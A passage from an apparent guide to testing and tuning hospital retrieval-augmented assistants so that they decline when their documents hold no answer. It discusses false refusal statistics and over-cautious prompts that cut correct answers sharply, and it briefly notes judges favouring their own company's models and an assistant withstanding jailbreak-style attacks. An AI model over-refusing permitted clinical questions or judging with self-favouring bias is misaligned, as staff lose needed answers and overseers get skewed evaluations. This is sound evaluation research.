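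Larger models don't seem to solve this. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted an error as self-consistent if 15 further attempts all repeated it. In two model families, other errors became rarer as the models grew, but self-consistent ones stayed about as common or increased slightly. Semantic entropy detected them no better than chance, which almost follows from the definition. More surprisingly, three other types of detector also did worse on them, including one trained on the model's internal activity.

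Using a different model to check the draft may help, because models often make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that the smaller Qwen2.5 14B consistently got wrong. But they gave the models no documents. In a hospital, both models would read the same gentamicin table and could both take the dose from it. In the pneumonia case from Rayeed and colleagues, all the models made the same kind of mistake.

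Retrieval probably makes agreement among the ten answers less informative, since all ten are based on the same passages. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the source passages in their tests because the models made too few errors when given them, so their results don't show how the method performs in RAG. A model's training can also keep its answers stable when the passages are useless. In *URAG* (2026), adding ten irrelevant documents lowered most systems' accuracy and certainty on two test sets, but had no effect on a third, where the model already did well without retrieval. A model trained on a textbook dialysis dose might therefore give that dose in all ten answers, whatever the guideline contains.

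Semantic entropy is still useful for finding unstable answers, for instance when a model interprets a complicated table differently each time. A hospital could run it overnight on common questions and have document owners review the questions whose answers vary most in meaning.

### Selecting text instead of writing it

A system can also extract its answer instead of writing one. The model only selects parts of the source, and software displays them unchanged. *Clean & Clear* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version at University College London Hospital (UCLH), in which a small model picks a topic from a fixed list, reads that topic's guideline with numbered lines, and returns the numbers of the relevant lines.

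The chatbot selected every line that the reference answers required, but only 43% of the lines it selected were needed. For the guideline on hot, swollen joints, only 10% were needed. The perfect recall came from running each question five times, whereas the seven doctors who tried the chatbot got a single run. They got answers to three set questions in 34 seconds on average, compared with 90 seconds when they searched the intranet themselves. They rated 85% of the answers to set questions "very relevant", but only 44% of the answers to questions they had made up, even though those questions concerned a guideline that the chatbot had.

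Quoted sentences can read abruptly on their own, so a model may write text to go around them. *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Kovács, Schmitt and Recski, 2025) describes a system that does this, built for a competition on answering questions from patients' records. One step selects sentences from the record, a model writes a template to suit the question, and software inserts the sentences word for word. The system found 57% of the essential sentences and scored 42.0 overall, compared with 30.7 for the organisers' much larger model.

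The template can mislead even when the sentences below it are genuine. In the paper's example, the template introduces the reasons for an emergency operation on a ruptured artery. Two of the sentences below it are about the rupture and the operation, but the third is about how well the wound was healing afterwards, which is not a reason for the operation. The competition's 75-word limit also forced the system to rewrite many answers, so those answers were no longer guaranteed to match the source word for word.

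*SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, June 2026) extends the UCLH approach. It compares selection by line number with other methods, including a draft-first method in which one model answers from memory and a second model copies out guideline sentences that support, correct or add to the draft. The main measure, term recall, is the share of medical terms in a reference answer that also appear in the system's answer.

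| Documents | Questions | Average guideline | Term recall, line numbers | Term recall, draft first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLH, acute care | 96 | 746 words | 95% | 88% |
| Somerset NHS trust, cancer care | 50 | 3,153 words | 55% | 62% |
| NICE, national guidelines | 500 | 5,224 words | 85–94% | 95–97% |

The first two rows show results for the open model GPT-OSS-120B, and the last gives the range for three other models.

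Part of the gap between UCLH and Somerset may come from how the reference answers were written. At UCLH, the researchers built them from guideline lines, which suits a system that selects lines, while in Somerset clinicians wrote them in their own words. Long output also raises recall. On the NICE questions, line selection returned 223 to 441 words on average for reference answers of 28 words, and a doctor would have to search that text for the relevant sentence.

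Clinicians also compared the 96 UCLH answers with the original guidelines. They found no major omissions in the answers built from line numbers, and rated 62.5% of them just right in length and content. When the model had to choose the smallest safe set of sentences instead, 16.7% of the answers had major omissions. For short protocols, it is apparently safer to include too many lines than too few.

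### Does extraction remove hallucination?

Ive and colleagues describe line selection as eliminating hallucination. It does prevent invented wording, because the model returns only line numbers and software prints the matching lines, so any dose on the screen must occur in the guideline. The draft-first method, in which a model copies the sentences itself, offers the same guarantee only if software compares each copied sentence with the source.

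But a genuine line may not answer the question. Clinicians rated four of the 96 UCLH answers irrelevant, although the guidelines covered all the questions and every line was genuine. The risk is greater when the guidelines hold no answer, and SafeLLM's prompts make it hard for the model to return nothing. The first requires exactly one guideline and includes the instruction "If no perfect match exists, select the closest relevant topic." The second has the model select as many relevant lines as possible and include a line when unsure. Neither prompt gives the option of selecting nothing, and the paper reports no test with unanswerable questions.

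For the dialysis question, the first step would probably choose the gentamicin guideline and the second the dosing table. The doctor would see the hospital's own words, with no sign that a model had chosen them for the wrong patient, and could find them more persuasive than an answer the model wrote. Because the system chooses only one guideline, it would also never read the kidney unit's protocol, if there is one. The researchers reason that questions about acute problems on a ward usually belong to a single guideline, but a question that combines a drug with a kidney treatment often won't.

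A model that includes lines when unsure has one advantage here. If the line excluding dialysis patients is above the table, the model may well select it, and the doctor can then see the mismatch.

A hospital can fix much of this with small changes. Both prompts should allow the answer "none", and the software should decline to answer when the model selects nothing. The first step should be able to choose several documents. As with chunks, each line should keep its heading, patient group and column names. Whether a model would select nothing for a near-scope question is untested, so the system would still need a separate check that the selected lines are enough to answer the question.

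### Delay, cost and remaining errors

The table compares these checks with the ones a system can make before it writes.

| Check | Extra work for one question | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Before: minimum search score | Almost none | Near matches that score well |
| Before: scope classifier | A tiny fraction of a second | Questions within the subject that the documents don't answer |
| Before: sufficiency rater | One model call | About one insufficient context in 13, in the test by Joren and colleagues |
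| After: claim checking | One call to split the draft and one check per claim | About 3% of accepted claims, in the cardiology study |
| After: semantic entropy | Ten more answers and up to 45 comparisons | Errors that the model repeats |
| Instead of writing: line selection | None beyond the two calls that replace writing | True lines that don't answer the question |

Small models can check claims quickly and cheaply. Ji and colleagues report about 0.3 seconds and $0.0004 per claim with small models on their own hardware, compared with 2.1 seconds and $0.02 with GPT-4.1. Checking an answer with five claims one after another would take 1.5 seconds and cost $0.002 with the small models, or 10.5 seconds and $0.10 with GPT-4.1. The small models are less reliable, though. They matched GPT-4.1's label for 87.4% of claims, but mostly because "neither supported nor contradicted" was by far the easiest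 label to reproduce. They did much worse at recognising supported and contradicted claims.

Semantic entropy needs the most computation. Under the formula in *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025), ten samples require 11 answers in all, each generated with the full set of retrieved passages, and 45 pairwise comparisons. Software can generate the answers in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't lower the cost. Shankar and colleagues cite the extra delay and cost as a drawback, and their scope classifier avoids both.

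Checking a draft also delays the start of the reply. Many assistants display a reply while the model is still writing it, so a doctor could read a wrong dose before the checker reaches it. The software must therefore hold back the whole draft until the check is finished. A system that declines before writing can respond at once and avoids generating an answer it would have to withhold.

For doses and local procedures, it is sensible to use both a sufficiency rater before writing and a claim check afterwards, since the rater is meant to catch missing answers and the claim check misread ones. Their error rates can be multiplied only if the two fail independently. Suppose the rater misses 8% of unanswerable questions and the claim check misses half of the wrong drafts that follow. With independent failures, wrong answers reach the user for 4% of unanswerable questions. If both accept the same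 near match, such as the table for reduced kidney function, the figure could be as high as 8%, and the claim check would add only delay.

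## Testing the system and setting how readily it declines

A team can make its assistant decline more or less readily by changing the instructions, the sufficiency check or the minimum confidence for showing an answer. To choose well among these settings, the team needs test questions for which it already knows whether the assistant should answer.

### Collecting the questions

The answerable questions should be staff questions in their original wording, taken for example from the pharmacy's telephone log or the intranet's search records. For each one, the document owner writes down the correct answer and marks the chunks that contain it. The unanswerable questions should include several kinds, because a system can handle one kind well and another badly.

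| Kind | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Real question from staff | A question from the telephone log that no document answers | Gaps that staff actually run into |
| Near-scope question | "What dose of gentamicin on dialysis?" | Noticing that one detail doesn't match |
| Source removed | A question about vancomycin doses, after someone has taken the vancomycin guideline out of a test copy | Declining when only neighbouring documents are left |
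| False premise | "How long do I wait after the second loading dose?", when there is only one | Correcting the user's mistake |
| Unrelated question | "Which shares should I buy?" | The minimum any system should manage |

Questions that a running assistant has declined are convenient to test with, but a test set made only of these leaves out the questions that the system answered even though its documents held no answer. Wilhelmi and colleagues checked the guideline only for the questions their chatbots had declined, although it may not have covered some of the answered ones either. A specialist should therefore also check a random sample of answered questions.

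Near-scope questions should be the largest group because they are the most dangerous. It helps to pair each one with a similar question that the documents do answer, such as the same gentamicin question asked about reduced kidney function. A system that declines both is declining gentamicin questions whether or not the guideline answers them.

Language models can draft many of these questions. *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Peng, Choubey and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that does this for any knowledge base. It covers six kinds of request: those that lack a necessary detail, rest on a false premise, make no sense, ask for something the system can't produce (such as a photo), raise safety concerns, or ask for facts that the knowledge base lacks. For the first five kinds, the tool picks a random chunk, then has a model write a request, explain why it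 fits the category, and check the result. For missing facts, it takes key phrases from the knowledge base, looks for recent news about them, writes questions from the news, and keeps those that the retrieved chunks don't answer. Three of the researchers reviewed 100 generated requests for each of two datasets and found that 92% fitted their category.

A hospital could write unanswerable test questions from its own new documents, since news is a poor source for it. For example, it could load last year's guidelines into a test copy of the system and ask about those added since. Thakur and colleagues made their unanswerable Minecraft questions in a similar way, from wiki pages newer than the knowledge base.

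Several details of the Minecraft method are worth copying. The researchers allowed at most two questions per chunk and ten per page, so that a few long pages didn't dominate. They removed questions containing words such as "new" or "recently", which would have hinted that the questions were unanswerable. They compared three question-writing models and chose the one whose answerable and unanswerable questions were hardest to tell apart by wording. They also kept questions that a player could answer only by assuming that an old rule applies to a new item, much like applying the kidney table to a patient on dialysis.

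### Confirming that the answer is absent

If the documents do answer a question labeled "unanswerable", the test marks a good answer as a failure. This happens easily when someone removes a source document but another one repeats the same rule. *Rethinking Agentic RAG*, a 2026 study of search methods, removed the supporting passages for 400 questions in each dataset. On one dataset, the systems still gave the correct answer 3% to 4% of the time. Either the model knew the answer from training or the remaining documents still contained it, and the only way to tell is to search those documents.

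The problem is much larger if a team labels questions by whether the search found the expected document. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, tested this shortcut on 858 conversation turns with four search methods. When none of the documents marked as correct had reached the model, the retrieved text still contained the answer in 28% of cases if the search was weak and 72% if it was strong, according to a model that read the text. The shortcut therefore becomes more misleading as the search improves. In one case, the question was why glucose meters don't pick up other sugars. The search had missed the marked document but found another, which explained that the meter's enzyme reacts only with glucose. The shortcut would reward a system for declining here and penalize it for answering correctly.

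Altering questions automatically is no safer. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) cut off the second half of the user's last message in medical conversations to remove important details. An audit of 33 shortened messages found that 14 could still be answered, and seven were requests for rewriting or administrative help, which didn't call for caution.

Another approach is to skip the search and give the model passages that don't answer the question. Brehme and Jatowt (2026) do this in *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* because checking a whole collection for an answer would take substantial extra work. This tests whether the model can decline, but not how it responds when the hospital's own search returns the most misleading near match.

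A hospital's collection is small enough to check thoroughly that a test question has no answer in it. Someone other than the question's author should search the whole collection using several wordings and look through the contents pages. A specialist, such as the infection pharmacist for a question about gentamicin, then confirms that no document gives the answer. If the two disagree, the team should drop the question. The team also has to repeat the check when documents change, because a new dialysis protocol, for example, could answer a question that the system was previously right to decline.

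### From replies to rates

Before counting results, the team has to decide which replies count as declining. *MARO* (2026), a comparison of question-answering systems for Korean policy reports, gives a separate category to replies that decline and then answer anyway. For a hospital, such a reply to an unanswerable question is a failure, and so is a statement that the thing asked about doesn't exist. Thakur and colleagues also score that kind of statement separately from a proper decline.

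A scoring scheme can count correctly declining to answer as a failure. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026) had doctors classify 1,285 messages that 112 patients sent to a Mayo Clinic assistant. The doctors counted a failure if a question was within the assistant's subject but the assistant had no answer because of a gap in its knowledge base. That rule makes sense for measuring whether patients got help, but in a test of declining it would score the correct reply to every near-scope question as a failure.

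Suppose a hospital tests its assistant on 200 questions and gets these invented results.

| | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Declined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 136 | 8 | 16 | 160 |
| Unanswerable | – | 12 | 28 | 40 |

Every answer to an unanswerable question counts as wrong, even if the dose happens to match a textbook. Four rates follow:

- Coverage is 156 / 200 = 78%, because the system answered 144 answerable and 12 unanswerable questions.
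- Selective accuracy is 136 / 156 = 87%.
- The false refusal rate is 16 / 160 = 10%.
- The share of unanswerable questions caught is 28 / 40 = 70%.

None of these measures is enough alone, because a system can catch every unanswerable question by declining everything, or avoid all false refusals by answering everything.

The 70% also depends on the mix of questions. Suppose the system caught all four unrelated questions, three of four false premises, six of eight questions with the source removed, six of eight real ones, and nine of 16 near-scope ones. The rate for near-scope questions is only 56%. Including more unrelated questions in the test would have raised the total without making the system safer, so the team should report each kind separately.

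In real use, unanswerable questions may be much rarer than one in five. If only 50 of 1,000 questions are unanswerable, a system with the same rates correctly declines 35 (70% of 50) and wrongly declines 95 (10% of 950). Only 27% of the 130 refusals staff see are correct. They could reasonably conclude that the assistant is useless at detecting when its documents hold no answer, and start rewording every question until it answers.

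About 62 of the 870 answers are wrong, 15 of them to unanswerable questions and about 47 to answerable ones. Selective accuracy rises from 87% to 93%, although the system has not changed. A hospital should therefore estimate the share of unanswerable questions in real use before relying on test results to forecast the system's performance.

### How many questions are enough

A small test leaves a wide range of possible true rates. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate that range. If p is the measured share and n the number of questions, the 95% interval runs between

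(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

In a trial in Oxford, an antibiotic assistant correctly declined 5 of 9 unanswerable questions, or 56%. The 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from about 27% to 81%, so the system could miss most unanswerable questions or decline about four in five.

For a perfect score on n questions, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval is n / (n + 3.84). The score of 30 out of 30 in the July study by Prabha and colleagues therefore supports a true rate of 89% or more for easy questions of the same kind.

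| Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 27% to 81% |
| 9 of 16 | 33% to 77% |
| 28 of 40 | 55% to 82% |
| 140 of 200 | 63% to 76% |
| 30 of 30 | 89% or more |
| 73 of 73 | 95% or more |
| 189 of 189 | 98% or more |

Catching nine of 16 near-scope questions is therefore hardly more informative than the Oxford result. A team needs at least a hundred near-scope questions to compare two settings on them, and more if the settings differ only slightly.

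The formula assumes that the questions are independent. Ten rewordings of the dialysis question will mostly succeed or fail together, so the team learns little more from them than from one. Collaco and colleagues note that their own intervals have the same weakness, because some patients sent many messages.

The team also needs two sets of questions, one for choosing the settings and one that it doesn't use until the final test. Otherwise the test results partly reflect how well the settings fit the questions used to choose them.

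### Letting a model grade the replies

A few specialists can label two hundred replies once, but repeating this after every change to the system would be too much work. Many teams therefore use a second language model as a judge. It receives the question, the reply and usually a reference answer, and labels the reply.

On the whole, judges can agree well with doctors. In the Mayo study, a judge given the doctors' own scheme assigned the same class to 93.1% of the messages. Because most replies fell into one class, chance alone would have produced 53% agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

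κ = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.931 − 0.531) / (1 − 0.531) = 0.85

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge was less accurate at grading how the assistant declined. The doctors found that the assistant had properly handled 44 (57%) of 77 messages outside its scope, such as questions about insurance or a simple thank-you. The rate was 65% according to the judge's labels. The judge and the assistant were both Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the judge might miss the same kinds of errors that the assistant makes.

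High overall agreement can hide weak results on the errors that matter most. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026), a judge matched the majority of three doctors on 96.2% of 79 questions about patient records, but on only 73% of the hallucinations. Wilhelmi and colleagues' judge rated correctness well but did poorly at deciding whether the retrieved guideline passages supported an answer, which is the judgment a test of declining relies on most. Its agreement with a rheumatologist on that task was only 0.38 on a scale similar to kappa.

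Judges also struggle to notice what a reply leaves out. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a study of eye-care questions, the judge agreed with a senior ophthalmologist more than a junior doctor did on accuracy (kappa 0.79 versus 0.66), but less on completeness (0.44 versus 0.57). A judge could well pass an answer that gives the right dose but leaves out a necessary blood test.

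AI judges can be too lenient or too strict. Afrasyab tested whether models responded appropriately when details were missing, with four AI judges and two independent clinicians rating 50 replies. The judges approved 66% to 84% of the replies, while the clinicians approved 52% and 70%. Judges also tended to favour models from their own company, enough to change which model looked safest. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a judge was too strict. It flagged all seven replies that doctors considered unsafe, but only about one in five of its flags was correct.

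The choice of judge matters a great deal for hospitals that can't send text to an outside company. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) at University Hospital Essen tested six models that a hospital can run itself. The models found between 13% and 90% of the errors that experts had marked in German patient letters, depending on the model and prompt. The best one missed 10% of the major or critical errors and raised many false alarms. Pakull and colleagues recommend using such judges to sort replies for expert review, not to replace the experts. They tested the judges on letters and summaries rather than answers from a RAG system, but nothing suggests that the judges would do better at the harder task of spotting an unsupported answer.

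When errors are rare, a larger share of a judge's alarms are false. In the Mayo study, the judge flagged 90% of the replies that doctors considered incorrect and 5.4% of the correct ones. At these rates, it would flag about 100 of the 870 answers above, of which 56 would be wrong, and it would miss six other wrong answers.

A hospital can divide the work so that a judge's weaknesses do little harm. The status word and the software's check for a dose already show whether the system declined. Specialists read every answer to an unanswerable question (the example has only 12) and every reply about a dose. The judge grades the rest, and specialists check the replies it flagged and a random sample of those it passed.

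### Tracing an error to its cause

A false refusal can come from an unreadable scan, a failed search or a model error, and wrong answers have just as many causes. Someone with the logs can find the cause by asking four questions in order.

1. Does a document in force contain the correct answer, in readable form? If not, the fault lies in the documents.
2. Does a chunk contain the answer together with its conditions? If not, the fault lies in the splitting.
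3. Did that chunk reach the model? If not, the search missed it or the reranker placed it too low.
4. If the chunk reached the model, did the model misread it, or did a later check block a good draft?

For a question that the documents don't answer, the team goes straight to checking the text the model received. If that text included the kidney table but not the line excluding dialysis, the error came from how the document was split. If the line was there and the model still gave a dose, the error came from generation, and the checks that should have stopped the answer also failed.

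Leung and colleagues automated a similar procedure, working backwards from the model's context. It assumes that the documents are sound, so a hospital has to check them separately. Their tool matched human reviewers on which step caused the error for only 57.8% of 377 wrong answers. It attributed too many errors to the model's generation step, including 40 that the reviewers had traced to retrieval. A team relying on the tool might therefore buy a new model when the search needed improving.

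When the cause of a failure is unclear, a tester can check quickly by giving the model the right chunk by hand and asking again. If the reply is now correct, the problem arose before generation. A hospital could also test its most important dose questions as Setiawan did, asking each one with supporting, degraded, missing and misleading passages.

Here is how the 36 failures in the invented test might turn out.

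| Failure | Documents | Splitting or search | Generation or checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 false refusals | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| 8 wrong answers to answerable questions | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 12 answers to unanswerable questions | 0 | 3 | 9 |

Making this system less cautious could correct at most five of the 16 false refusals. In the other 11, the model never received the answer, so a less cautious setting would only lead it to guess.

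### Choosing the threshold

Once the team has repaired what it can, it has to decide how sure the system should be before it answers. This depends on the consequences. Let b be the value of a correct answer, c the cost of a wrong one and d the cost of declining. If the chance of being right is p, answering is worth p × b − (1 − p) × c on average, and declining is worth −d. Answering is therefore better when

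p > (c − d) / (b + c)

With b = 1, c = 9 and d = 1, the threshold is 8 / 10 = 0.8. Only the ratios between these values matter, so nobody has to assign an absolute value to an error. The people who deal with the consequences, such as pharmacists and ward nurses, can decide how many unnecessary telephone calls they would accept to avoid one wrong answer.

| Question | b | c | d | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds |
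|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting hours | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Ordinary ward procedure | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Drug dose | 1 | 99 | 1 | 0.98 |

A wrong dose can injure a patient, while a wrong visiting time wastes a journey, so a single threshold for declining would be either too lenient for doses or too strict for visiting times. The software could choose the threshold by document type and use the strictest one when a question involves several types.

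The harm from declining also varies. If a doctor needs a dose urgently and can't reach anyone, d might be 20, and the threshold for doses would fall to 79 / 100 = 0.79. Putting a working on-call number in every decline would be better, because it lowers d and lets the hospital keep the strict threshold. For doses and local procedures, the rule applies only after the sufficiency check has passed.

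A team can also compare settings by adding up their results. Suppose a stricter setting declines 90% of unanswerable questions. Of the answerable questions, it answers 80% correctly and 2% wrongly, and declines the other 18%. The table compares it with the earlier setting over 2,000 questions, 100 of them unanswerable.

| | Earlier setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 1,615 | 1,520 |
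| Wrong answers | 125 | 48 |
| Declined | 260 | 432 |
| Total value if c = 9 | 230 | 656 |
| Total value if c = 2 | 1,105 | 992 |

The stricter setting is clearly better for ward procedures and slightly worse for visiting hours.

Instructing the system to be more cautious can sharply reduce its correct answers. Peng and colleagues tried three instructions with the same system on a set of difficult questions. The default gave 49% correct answers and acceptable replies to 62% of unanswerable requests. A more cautious instruction gave 44% correct answers and 86% acceptable replies, which many hospitals would accept. The strictest gave 88% acceptable replies, but correct answers fell to 16%. Their joint score combines the two rates but treats a wrong answer to an answerable question like a false refusal, since neither is correct. A hospital should distinguish between these two errors, as the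 cost rule does.

The rule works only if the system's confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers it reports with 0.8 confidence are right. Suppose a system reports 0.9 confidence for a group of answers of which only 70% are right. With a threshold of 0.8, it shows them all, and each scores 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2 on average, compared with −1 for declining. To find such errors, the team groups its test answers by reported confidence and compares each group's confidence with the share that were right. It can then replace the reported confidence with the measured share, or correct it with a fitted formula such as logistic regression.

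The adjusted confidence depends on how common unanswerable questions are. In the example, 87% of the answers were right in the test but 93% would be right in use, so confidence fitted to the test alone would be too low. Weighting each test question to reflect its real frequency corrects this.

To show that drug-dose answers above the threshold are right at least 98% of the time, a team would need 189 correct dose answers in a row, each checked by a specialist. A hospital that can't collect that many has no sound basis for a threshold of 0.98. It could instead have the assistant show the relevant dosing table, with its heading and exclusions, and let the doctor interpret it.

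## What hospital trials show and what to watch after launch

Even after preparing its documents well and testing its assistant thoroughly, a hospital may not know how the assistant will perform with real staff. Hospital trials and records of everyday use provide some evidence, but few have examined whether the assistant declines when it should.

### A trial at Oxford University Hospitals

Which bacteria are common and which antibiotics they resist vary from place to place, so an antibiotic assistant has to follow its own hospital's guidelines. *An antibiotic chatbot* (Eyre, Corrigan and colleagues, June 2026) describes one built for Oxford University Hospitals. It searches the guidelines using keywords and a medical embedding model. An open model that runs on local computers, gpt-oss-20b, then writes the answer from the sections found.

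To test the assistant, the researchers had a language model grade its answers to 200 simulated questions and had at least two infection specialists review each answer to 66 questions written by people. The guidelines covered 57 of those 66.

| Questions | Number | Fully correct | Partly correct | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, attempted by the assistant | 186 | 162 (87%) | 14 (8%) | 10 (5%) |
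| Written by people, covered by the guidelines | 57 | 46 (81%) | 10 (18%) | 1 (2%) |

The assistant did not attempt the other 14 simulated questions. If the guidelines covered all 200, it falsely refused 7% of them. Counting these 14 as failures lowers the share of fully correct answers to 81%, the same as in the specialists' review.

Without the guidelines, the same small model answered only 21 of the 186 questions fully correctly, or 11%. GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, answered 92 of 200 fully correctly, or 46%, although the researchers had asked it for locally relevant advice. Some of its other answers may have been reasonable elsewhere, but a doctor in Oxford needs answers that match Oxford's guidelines. These results are good evidence for giving a model the hospital's own documents.

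The assistant was much worse at declining than at answering. It gave an at least partly correct answer to 56 of the 57 questions that the guidelines covered, but recognised only five of the nine that they didn't cover. Nine questions are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The four it missed are most worrying if they were near-scope questions.

When the assistant did recognise a gap, it advised the user to consult a specialist, according to EMJ's *Antibiotic Chatbot Shows Promise but Safety Gaps Remain*. In the specialists' review, according to the same report, about 86% of the answers contained no errors, and the errors in the rest included unsuitable antibiotics and wrong doses. If the 86% refers to the 57 covered questions, about eight answers contained an error, so most of the ten partly correct answers were partly wrong, not just incomplete.

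Accuracy also fell in complicated cases, such as patients with reduced kidney function. In these cases, general rules have exceptions and doctors are most likely to look something up.

Eyre and colleagues also tried a version that worked in several stages. The share of fully correct answers rose from 81% to 84%, or about two more questions out of 57, which is too small a gain to show that the extra stages help. The typical response time rose from 12 to 15 seconds. The researchers concluded that the assistant needs further safety mechanisms before routine use.

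### Three trials with little or no test of declining

Trials of three other hospital assistants had encouraging results, but none tested near-scope questions in a way that would help a hospital judge the gentamicin case.

| Assistant | Test | Main result | Test of declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic guide search, Hospital Israelita Albert Einstein, São Paulo | 20 doctors, 10 simulated cases, 120 responses | Found the right protocol in 83% of responses; 71% of those were correct | None |
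| Ask Eolas, a large London teaching hospital | 45 staff, 15 for each of three tools | 15 of 15 prescriptions correct, compared with 9 and 7 for the other tools | None |
| Website assistant, Ziekenhuis Oost-Limburg, Belgium | 302 test questions, no real visitors | Passed 296 of the 299 questions counted | Mainly safety refusals and deliberate attacks |

If the São Paulo assistant found the right protocol 83% of the time and 71% of those responses were correct, then only about 59% of all responses (0.83 × 0.71) used the right protocol and were correct. According to *Enhancing antimicrobial stewardship using a retrieval-augmented generation large language model*, the main cause of wrong antibiotic recommendations was failure to retrieve the correct protocol.

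The São Paulo assistant's instructions also conflict on what to do when the protocols contain no answer. One tells it to use papers and websites and cite them. Another forbids it to recommend any drug that the protocols don't cover. A doctor who asked about an uncovered drug could get either a dose from a website or a refusal, depending on which instruction the model followed. A third, more useful instruction requires the assistant to say so explicitly if a drug or the length of treatment is missing for a case.

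The London trial had a stronger design. In *Enhancing quality of antimicrobial prescribing through ‘Ask Eolas’ (language model)*, Waldock, Gilchrist and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned staff to use the hospital's guidelines as PDF files, an app that arranges the guidelines by body system, or the same app with Ask Eolas, a RAG assistant, added. The marking was strict, so prescribing nine days of treatment instead of ten counted as an error.

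All 15 prescriptions written with Ask Eolas were correct, compared with nine with the app and seven with the PDFs. The paper reports a p-value below 0.001 for both comparisons. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the tools were equally good. Recalculating it from the published counts gives about 0.002 for the PDFs and 0.02 for the app, so the evidence is good but weaker than the paper states. A tool that is right 80% of the time could also get all 15 prescriptions correct.

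The trial can't show whether Ask Eolas would decline to answer, because the researchers chose cases in which following the guideline was right. They also recruited staff by emailing users of the app, and say the result may be a best case.

Participants in the trial also had to reach their own decision before they saw the assistant's recommendation, which makes people less likely to accept a suggestion uncritically. This protection may not carry over to a ward, because a doctor who opens the assistant to look up an unfamiliar dose has no decision of their own to compare with the answer.

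Both antibiotic trials measured how confident users felt. In London, median confidence was 94 out of 100 with Ask Eolas, 72 with the PDFs and 68 with the app. In São Paulo, doctors gave an average of 5 out of 5 when asked whether the system made them more confident in choosing antibiotics, though many of its responses were wrong. A hospital therefore shouldn't treat user confidence as evidence that the answers are correct.

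Waldock and colleagues suggest that a future version should score its own confidence, and that users could act on answers scoring 80 or more out of 100 without further review. If a score of 80 means an 80% chance of being right, that threshold is far too low for a drug dose.

The Belgian assistant instead helps visitors to the hospital's website find departments, doctors and practical information, and its developer designed it never to give medical advice. The developer's thesis reports that it passed all 14 questions that called for a safety refusal and withstood all 12 attacks that used machine-generated text to try to make a model break its rules. The safety refusals typically took less than a tenth of a second because the software classified and blocked the questions before searching. They therefore don't show whether the assistant can detect when retrieved text lacks an answer.

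It also passed all 13 questions labelled out of scope, but as with the Mayo Clinic's perfect refusal scores, a small set of this kind is little evidence of how a system handles near-scope questions. The developer had run earlier versions on part of the same question set, so the overall score of 99% may partly reflect improvements made for those questions. According to the thesis, the most important next step is a study with real visitors.

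### Why complaints are not enough

Hospitals often neglect to monitor these systems once they are in use. A systematic review by Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), *Large language models in real world clinical workflows*, lists this among the main challenges. A button for reporting bad answers is the easiest form of monitoring, but experience in Brussels shows its limits.

Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc built an assistant into its electronic patient records. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) reports that 28 doctors held 482 conversations with it during a one-month pilot, or about 17 each. After the hospital opened it to all staff, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations in five months, or about three per user each month. Some users may have started partway through, so the two figures aren't directly comparable,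 but a pilot with a few keen doctors is a poor guide to everyday use.

Feedback fell after the pilot. The researchers conclude that people volunteer fewer reports once a system becomes routine, and that hospitals also need automated monitoring. A team that counted only complaints could have mistaken the drop for an improvement.

Users also can't report errors they don't notice. A doctor who receives a plausible gentamicin dose for a patient on dialysis has no reason to complain, but one who is correctly told that the guideline gives no such dose may be annoyed enough to mark the reply as unhelpful. A team that aims only to reduce complaints may therefore end up making the assistant answer questions it should decline.

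Newer deployments have provided little evidence on this so far. Enda and colleagues' assistant has run at Hokkaido University Hospital since September 14, 2026. When they published their results in October, they still planned to study its effects on users and their work.

### Predicting which answers users will reject

In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) studied an assistant built into the patient records of an American academic medical centre. Between September 2025 and April 2026 it handled 74,729 interactions, but users rated only 1,196 of them (1.6%) with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Ratings were also uneven across staff. Doctors in training used the assistant often but rarely rated it, while nurses rated it much more readily.

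The researchers used these ratings to predict a thumbs-down before the assistant had written anything. Their method works as follows.

1. Software turns the question into an embedding and adds the user's job, the department and which of two language models will answer.
2. A logistic regression, fitted to earlier ratings, converts this information into a risk of rejection.
3. Each week, the team adds the newest ratings and fits the formula again.

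Over 19 weeks, the predictions had an AUROC of 0.719, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Using only the question, without information about who was asking and where, lowered it to 0.618.

Users rejected 168 of the 427 rated answers in the test period. The table shows the results at three of the thresholds the researchers tried.

| Threshold | Questions flagged | Rejected answers caught | False alarms |
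|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 25 | 22 of 168 | 3 |
| Middle | 263 | 138 of 168 | 125 |
| Broad | 415 | 167 of 168 | 248 |

Unell and colleagues suggest using the strict setting to decline questions in advance and a broad one to trigger extra checks. Most of the strict setting's flags are correct, but it misses 146 rejected answers. The broad setting flags 97% of all questions, so using it is almost the same as checking every answer.

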